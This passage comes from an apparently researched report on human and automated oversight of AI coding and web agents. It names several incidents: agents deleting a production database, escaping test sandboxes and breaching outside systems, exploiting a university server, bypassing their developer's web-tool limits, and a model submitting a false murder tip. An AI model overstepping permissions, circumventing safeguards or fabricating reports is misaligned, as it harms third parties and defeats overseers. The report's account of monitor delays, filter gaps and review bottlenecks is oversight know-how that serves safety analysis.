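The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language and should have refused more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers might see dozens of technical commands with a single bad one among them, which is much closer to a programmer's working day. People seem able to judge an agent's actions when there are few of them and bad ones are common.

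*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment, on how people review finished work. Thirty-six people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent while sensors recorded their gaze and heart rate. Each participant received correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, and code with a silent defect that passed the checks. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A reviewer's confidence and the amount of checking they do are therefore poor guides to whether they have reviewed the work properly.

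The same habits show up in ordinary use, though the causes are harder to separate. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes halved. The reviewers may have grown lax, or the agents may have improved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than other developers for six of seven types of action.

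Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 the user had approved all actions in advance. In 31, the permission prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files, much as a prompt at PocketOS would have done. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm.

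### Agents that wear down their supervisors

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these failures come from the way companies build agents. The user has to work and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, then interrupts with a request that takes expert knowledge to judge. Routine requests lead people to answer quickly and out of habit, and it is hard to switch to slow thinking when an unusual one arrives.

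The damage also builds up over time. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who delegate work to AI, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions, which did not happen with Bainbridge's machines. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, and the next user will have even less information for judging the agent's work.

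Their evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. Research on earlier automation supports the claim that people lose skill and attention, and studies of AI users are beginning to suggest the same. The training loop is a prediction, which they call "potential", and nobody has yet shown it in a deployed agent.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they have to keep in their heads. They partly agree with those who expect better explanations to solve the problem, but point out that explanations can be wrong, can increase unjustified trust and need attention that tired users lack.

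Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction, such as having users write down their own view before they see the agent's. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, plant known errors in the agent's output, and stop rewarding people for the amount they approve. All this takes time, and users tend to dislike systems that slow them down. Measuring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has tested all these measures together, so it isn't known whether they would make people reliable enough.

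### Amazon's case against constant approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, wants to reserve human approval for cases where it is absolutely necessary. In an interview with The Register (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*), he compares approval prompts to alarms in an emergency department. A new nurse reacts to every alarm but stops responding after weeks of false ones, and eventually one is real. He says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

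Anthropic's experiment supports his account of the decline. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even fresh testers approved about 83% of them, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, and breaks or rotation could fix only that part.

Amazon instead holds a named person responsible for each agent without requiring that person to approve every step. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, every agent has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted on somebody's behalf. Whoever deployed the agent is accountable for any outage it causes. This gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it doesn't stop a command from reaching a database, so Amazon also adds layers of restrictions on what an agent may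 do.

After a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and blamed that one on an engineer who followed bad advice an agent had taken from an outdated internal page. The extra reviews are more consistent with Brandwine's advice than they may seem, because a senior engineer who examines a finished change has more information to judge by than a programmer who approves a stream of commands.

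### Fewer prompts, for graver actions

People do push back when they are asked about something that matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they don't like it, so this doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one, but they are clearly reading the plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers start overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan the work. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up.

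*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether people can recover from an action, with stronger warnings when they can't. That would have helped at PocketOS only if the software had classified volume deletion through Railway's API as permanent. Asking less often also requires somebody to decide beforehand which actions are serious. The PocketOS agent identified its environment as staging, so a rule to ask only about production would not have triggered if it relied on the agent's description.

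Users also find this sorting difficult. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but 148 overreaching actions still went ahead, 133 of them after a person approved the prompt. Seeing fewer prompts did not by itself make people more careful with the rest.

### Automated checks

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. Besides the experiment, it examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker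 with synthetic attempts to get harmful actions past it. After Anthropic made improvements, the share of attempts that the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%.

An automated check works as well on the hundredth command as on the first, but it misses some harmful commands, and users who no longer see prompts may not notice. It can also block legitimate work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

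*Shall We Approve?* proposes a checker that runs each command first and judges it by its effects rather than its wording, because the same routine clean-up command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. This approach suits commands that change files on the programmer's own machine, but it's much harder to apply to a call like the one at PocketOS, which takes effect on another company's servers as soon as it runs.

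### Narrow permissions and a way back

A restricted token works even when the agent guesses badly or its user is tired. Few developers set such restrictions. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a search of 10,008 code repositories that tentatively found that fewer than 1% of agents' configuration files declare any limits on permissions. This is partly because of the work involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent in a sealed-off environment as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

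An agent may also try to get around limits on its permissions. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, become fixed on deleting and recreating it, and try another route when told they lack permission. He gets better results by explaining why the action is forbidden, but an explanation is still only an instruction, and instructions did not stop the PocketOS agent. A token with narrow permissions protects a database only if the agent cannot find a broader token in another file.

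The remaining option is to delay deletion so that the damage can be undone. The delay uses some of the provider's storage and causes problems for scripts that rely on the space being freed immediately. Forty-eight hours is long enough for someone to notice that a whole database is missing, but people may not notice the loss of a few records in that time.

Restoring data does not undo everything an agent has done with it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. A backup also cannot undo a payment or an email that an agent has already sent.

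Undo functions can also fail. In July 2026 a Railway customer who had accidentally deleted a volume of test data tried to recover it within the grace period. According to the customer's post, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), the volume reattached to a service but stayed marked for deletion, and its files remained unreadable. A company relying on the grace period should practise a restore beforehand.

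## AI laboratories that check their own agents after the fact

The companies that build AI agents also use them to work on their own software and in tests of new models. These laboratories ask people to approve some commands, and they also check the agents' work after the fact. They keep a transcript of each session, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning and every command it ran. After the session, a second AI model reads the transcript and flags anything suspicious. Other software filters the flags, and a small team of people reads the rest.

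A check of this kind can prevent the agent's next actions and gives people a chance to undo the damage, but it comes too late to prevent the action that triggered it.

### Where the 30 minutes come from

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an imaginary AI company whose agents write code. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition is close to the time condition, with reversal counted as a way of stepping in.

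Carlucci and colleagues imagine a company that takes about 30 minutes to bring a suspicious session to a human reviewer. The figure comes from OpenAI's March 2026 post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, but they define it inconsistently, in one place as the time from the end of the session to human review and in another as the time from detection to review. According to their summary of the post, OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and produced roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or about seven a day.

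If the time to review is measured from the end of a session, a reviewer may not see a mistake made in the first minute of an eight-hour task until almost eight and a half hours later. Anthropic has reported that its staff often gave one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, tasks that lasted hours or a whole day.

Half an hour is 200 times as long as the PocketOS agent took to delete a database, but some other incidents last much longer. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitors running. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors in the replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and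 more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have given people ample time to shut the agents down.

OpenAI ran the replay test itself, on an incident it already understood. In July, nobody got such an alert because OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for the tests where the escape began, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports.

### A stop command that comes too late

One of the methods that Carlucci and colleagues used, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats a company as a hierarchy of controllers who give commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, and if it ends too soon or lasts too long.

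The analysis identified eight hazards. In the sixth, the agents work faster than the company can detect a problem and intervene. Carlucci and colleagues propose that the company notice when this happens, then slow the agents down or hold back their output until the checks have caught up. The same kind of delay gave the billing company's engineer more time.

The paper also describes a security team that orders an agent to shut down after it has already produced something harmful. The team may have seen the problem at once and then waited for permission, or the warning may have sat in a queue. In another version, automated systems have already used the agent's output, so shutting the agent down changes little. In all these cases every part works, including the stop command, but the command is sent too late to help. The paper classifies the late command under safeguards that don't match the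 model's abilities, although the sixth hazard describes it better.

Somebody also needs the authority to order that a model be paused or restricted. Carlucci and colleagues searched the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with related reports and laws, for the people responsible for each decision. They found an executive who may allow staff to start using a new model before its audit is complete, but nobody named as able to pause or restrict a model already in use. Each company may well have such a person without naming them in these documents. Knight Capital had a similar gap in assigned responsibility.

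### A risk score that arrives after the merge

A second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks for ways a system can go wrong while every part does its job reasonably well. At the imaginary company, a programmer submits the agent's change, automated tests and a human reviewer check it, and the company merges it into the shared code. The monitor gives the session a risk score to help decide whether to merge the change. But the monitor runs after the session, so the score may arrive after the merge.

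Suppose a session ends at 2:00, the reviewer approves the change at 2:10 and the score comes at 2:30. The reviewer has relied on the code, the agent's explanation of it and the programmer's endorsement, without seeing the score, the only independent opinion available. Holding the merge until 2:30 would fix this and delay the change by twenty minutes. Without the hold, the company can still remove the change after seeing the score, but by then other programs may depend on it.

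Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before the code tends to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently, and that this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. They also expect the controls to weaken together. As agents submit more changes, the number of reviewers stays the same, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, and staff remove alarms that have never caught anything. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all weaken oversight, so several checks may miss the same problem.

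All of this describes how a laboratory could fail. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents and combined several companies' practices into one. They had no operational data on how often a score comes late or a reviewer misses something, and they deliberately give no probabilities. The second method is meant for observing people at work, but the researchers could only read companies' accounts of how the work is supposed to go. It also assumes that nobody is trying to get around the controls. An AI model generated about 250 of the scenarios in which a command comes late or goes wrong. The researchers checked them, but another team might have produced a different list.

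Laboratories could settle much of this by measuring it. The paper recommends that they give auditors figures such as the time from alert to intervention and the number of agent-written changes per available reviewer. It also recommends keeping the detailed figures confidential, since they could help an attacker.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Writing as a witness, it claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, and the model left the name and contact fields blank, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

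The model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they did not rule out sending forms. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

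Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on 7 October. The police called this "two-month delay" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, closer to three months, and almost 90% of it passed before Anthropic found the submission. Even if Anthropic had called the police within an hour of finding it, the tip would have been in police records for ten weeks.

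The decision window stayed open after the model sent the form, because Anthropic could still have warned the police before a detective followed up the tip. A monitor with a 30-minute delay would have raised the alarm just before midnight, which would probably have been soon enough. The tip did not harm the investigation because it went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached investigators. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic told them to look.

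Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the cases it covers, though Anthropic did little to limit the impact in Philadelphia. The department objected to the delay and also to the act itself, because the system had presented made-up information as coming from someone who knew about a killing.

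Some of Anthropic's other discoveries took longer. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. On 23 July, Anthropic began a review that uncovered three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, it found a fourth, from January.

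| Incident | Time until the laboratory noticed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model reaches the internet during training, September 2026 | 15 minutes |
| Claude sends the false tip, July 2026 | 72 days |
| Claude enters an outside system, April 2026 | About three months |
| Claude enters an outside system, January 2026 | About seven months |

OpenAI's September case went much better. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it came, while the training run was still under way. According to Diario TI, OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the barriers around them. OpenAI chose to publish this example, so the case may not be typical.

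### Agents that worked around restrictions

Most of the cases in Anthropic's October report involved what the company calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. After getting an error from a university's public analysis tool, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the software and exploited the flaw to run commands on the university's server. In two other cases, a model accessed public data that normally requires a fee. Several models bypassed limits that Anthropic had placed on its own web tools to block attacks.

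This last group is the clearest case of deliberate circumvention, because the models avoided a safeguard that their own developer had set. The two with the fee look more like PocketOS, where an agent used access that nobody had intended for its task. Other cases in the report were mistakes. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

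Structural losses of oversight and deliberate circumvention were therefore both present, and they need different remedies. The missing rule about forms and the 72 days before anyone noticed the tip were structural problems that would have occurred even with a model that followed every rule. But a rule against sending forms would have done little to stop a model that treats rules as obstacles.

Task design also contributed to the circumvention. Search Engine Journal reports that many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. Some of Anthropic's training environments had rewarded models for getting past restrictions on their tools, and the company is now repairing or removing those environments, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

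### More transcripts than people can read

After finding the January case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

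A team of about 150 people would need a full year to read the 9.2 million transcripts at two minutes each. Reading all 481 million in the same time would take about 8,000 people. Most of the transcripts were surely harmless and many came from training, so nobody would propose reading them all. But people can see only the small amount that software selects for them. Carlucci and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from April 2026 in which human reviewers read about thirty summaries a week.

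The paper lists this dependence on automated filters as a hazard, and Anthropic has already encountered it. The company's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic used an AI agent to save time, and the search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these transcripts, one of which contained the January incident, only while gathering files to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

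OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen on to the next stage anyway, to catch what the screen missed, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. Its most sensitive traffic goes straight to the next stage. The sample can show roughly how much the screen misses, but only if the next stage catches what the screen did not. The next stage is another AI model, so both could miss the same things.

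Transcripts are also harder to check when many agents work together, and adding reviewers would not solve this. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised, so a person reading one agent's transcript would have seen only part of the plan. The last automated stage of OpenAI's checks now compares transcripts of sensitive work with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

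*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that oversight of such systems can become overloaded before people can intervene. The report sorts systems by who governs the agents. A company that governs every agent in a system can change or stop any part of it, but it loses that control when its agents deal with agents belonging to others. The same happens when an agent uses a public website. Anthropic can remove a bad change from its own code, for example, but it could not take back a tip in the police department's records.

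### DeepMind's assumption about ordinary oversight

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases for AI models rely partly on human oversight. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind reasoned that a model could do so only if it was as good at acting unseen as the most skilled people and understood its own situation well enough. Its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

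The first of these requirements depends on the claim that employees under a company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm. If so, an AI under similar oversight would have to be unusually stealthy to cause severe harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined this argument. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, just a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past for all but the most skilled staff.

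They offered two counter-examples, Knight Capital and the security company CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In both cases, a single change got past the ordinary checks without any stealth.

CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight's $460 million loss falls short of that. Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about a model that intends harm. A model that needed many steps to do its damage would have to stay hidden throughout, so stealth would matter again. But if one careless change can cost billions before anyone intervenes, one malicious change could too. DeepMind would need to show that its oversight catches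 such changes before they take effect, which monitoring after the fact cannot do.

The reviewers also praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning openly, but could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide anything. They had little contact with the company. In the published argument, DeepMind does not say which employees would use the model or what oversight would apply to them, so the reviewers had no specific oversight system to assess.

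### Why laboratories accept the delay, and where they no longer do

Because close reading takes a lot of computing, OpenAI starts with automated screens that need little computing and uses more on the cases that look suspicious. A later check can also draw on more information. OpenAI's investigating agent can go through the available transcripts and reconstruct the order of events, while a check before each command can use only the events so far. Much of what an agent does inside a laboratory is reversible. An engineer can usually remove a bad change that has been in the company's own code for half an hour.

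Laboratories also had a reason to run tests on the open internet, where errors are harder to undo. Developers compare their models on public tests of web search, and those tests use the live internet by default. Running the tests offline makes the results harder to compare.

The incidents of 2026 have made the laboratories less willing to rely on checking agents after the fact. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program, called a classifier, that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had its own incident while testing a Claude model, is also introducing monitoring that should block agents in real time, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples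 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

OpenAI has shortened the delay before it checks its agents' work, but has not eliminated it. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) says the aim is for responders to intervene before incidents escalate. For training runs of its most advanced models and for internal coding, the company now checks at the end of each agent turn, and it plans to leave no more than 30 minutes between checks. In March, the 30-minute figure referred to the delay before review. With a 30-minute limit between checks, a mistake made early in an eight-hour task would no longer have to go unchecked until the end.

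Anthropic told the police that it had ended the automated process behind the false homicide tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. In October it set a stricter preset limit by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, not only in cybersecurity and some other high-risk ones. It also dropped some public tests and moved others offline.

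The suspension is to last until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. In the company's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every one of the reported cases. That is a minimum requirement, since engineers can build a tool around cases they already know. A harder test would use incidents the designers had not seen. Anthropic announced no change to web access in the products it sells, so customers' agents can still fill in forms on live websites.

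## Claude on classified military networks

In court filings in 2026, Anthropic said that it cannot monitor, change or shut down Claude on the US military's classified networks. It has no transcripts of that use to search, whereas it could search 481 million transcripts when it wanted to know how often its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic could not step in even in slow work, such as an analyst spending a week with Claude on one report, because it has no channel to the system.

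Anthropic said this while suing the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had declared the company a supply chain risk, at first largely because it feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a war.

### What isolation does

Claude has run on the government's classified networks since June 2024, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses.

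On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. A classified network usually has no connection to outside networks, which protects secrets and makes tampering harder. According to DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable*, this isolation can also block remote access, updates and data transfers, limiting a supplier's ability to correct harmful behaviour later.

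Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest description of the arrangement. Anthropic hands the model to the department or to a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. The model does not change by itself after that. Anthropic cannot read the prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

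Most of this comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic's staff, who had an interest in playing down the company's power. The government had just as strong an interest in contradicting them but offered no evidence that they were wrong.

### Checks before delivery and at each replacement

As with the Mars landing, the developer has to do its work beforehand. Anthropic trains the model. The department and the cloud companies that host it then run their own tests, which Anthropic does not supervise, before anyone may use it in operations. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers.

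Nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to change its behaviour. The new model goes through the same tests and then replaces the old one. At each replacement, Anthropic can correct faults and the department can refuse the new version. Between replacements, only the department can act. If Anthropic learns from its commercial customers that a model behaves dangerously, the copy on the classified network will have the same fault until the department removes or replaces that copy.

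Tests find common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one task in 10,000. A thousand randomly chosen test tasks would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and testers would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. They can do far better if they know which faults to look for. A department that worries about refusals in missile defence, for example, can test missile defence tasks. Both kinds of testing could still miss a fault that appears only in circumstances nobody thought of.

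### Whose oversight is lost

After delivering the model, Anthropic has none of the abilities that human oversight requires. The department runs the model, so it can keep records of its use and stop using it at any time. It is less able to judge the model, because nobody can inspect the workings of a large model as an engineer inspects a machine. The department may also keep records that nobody reads, as the disputed accounts of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza suggest.

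This was a structural loss for the developer, and the customer wanted it. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Most armed forces would probably say the same of any supplier.

Anthropic's loss matters because the company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a person. Lin accepted as undisputed that on military systems these two conditions are purely contractual. If an officer broke them, Anthropic would have no technical means of finding out.

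Anthropic could still ask how Claude was being used, which is one of the few ways a supplier can check on a product it cannot see in use. According to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, an Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a conversation with a software contractor. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. The government still cited the question in court as a reason for distrust.

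Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two conditions. The supplier would then have been in the loop for those uses, much as the Air Force's controllers were for Patriot batteries after the shootdowns of 2003. Lin's ruling contains no other account of the proposal, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

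### From a kill switch to a poisoned update

In a memo of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to do so. His next declaration, a week later, dealt only with the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

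Anthropic had answered the original fear in an April filing with the federal appeals court in Washington, saying it had no visibility, no technical control and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model, as Axios' *Anthropic* reports.

The fear about new versions is harder to answer. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes a July hearing at which the government's lawyer, James Harlow, compared Claude with a rifle. A buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but cannot do that with an AI model, and each new version gives the developer another chance to add an undisclosed restriction. Harlow's example was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some legitimate requests in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Still, the case shows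 that a restriction designed for the general public can unintentionally hinder a government user.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every advanced model is opaque and every developer has privileged access to its own, so neither fact singles out Anthropic. He added that a saboteur would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage, rather than start a public argument over contract terms. His reply is a convincing answer to the charge that Anthropic is an enemy, but it does less to address the concern that a supplier's training choices, honest or not, affect what a military system will do months later.

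### Two courts and two statutes

The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

On 27 August 2026 Lin struck down the first designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no basis for suspecting Anthropic of that. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The day after the department formally designated Anthropic, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting it of sabotage. The ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

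On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind the designation covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, whatever its motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and that the ruling would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for insisting on terms the government disliked.

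The majority's argument does not depend on a kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas suggested at the May hearing setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the model would still be unpredictable. So the appeals court's decision does not contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic has no control after delivery.

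The judges differ on what Anthropic can do before delivery. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, while Lin accepted that the company had no technical means of enforcing its conditions on the department. Katsas is right that a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks. It is much less clear whether Anthropic had trained Claude Gov this way to enforce its two conditions, since the only refusals Lin's ruling describes came from the commercial model.

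Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. No news of a decision had appeared by early December.

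Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. It had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC in an interview on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

### Models with published weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish them, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer, like Anthropic with the Pentagon, can't watch what the copies do or switch them off. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

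| | Commercial service | Classified network | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor use | Developer and customer | Military | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who can change the model | Developer | Developer, by supplying a new one that the military accepts | Anyone with a copy |
| Who can stop it | Developer or customer | Military | Each holder, for that copy only |

The military is a single, known customer that tests the model and signs a contract. It can also order its staff to remove every copy, as it was doing in 2026. Nobody can recall published weights, because nobody knows who has them, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can therefore prevent misuse by changing the model only before the first download, so it has to finish all its testing by then.

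Publishing a model's weights also has advantages for oversight. Outside researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission, and no company can cut off a user, such as a defence ministry, that runs the weights on its own network. The ministry would still have to worry about what the developer had trained into the model.

### Who should hold the stop function

A remote stop function would give Anthropic back some of its oversight if the company discovered a dangerous fault or learned that the military was breaking its conditions. But the function needs a channel into the classified network, and a foreign intelligence service that captured the channel could use it as well. Even if only Anthropic could use it, a shutdown could leave soldiers without a tool they were relying on. Anthropic would also have to decide whether to stop Claude without knowing what was happening on the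 network, unless it could read the prompts. In that case, secrets would be leaving the network too.

The appeals court's ruling gives suppliers another reason not to build in a way to cut off customers' access. The National Law Review article warns that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate a software company simply because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the government, and its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Anthropic lost even though it had no such ability on classified networks, and a company that did have it would be in a worse position.

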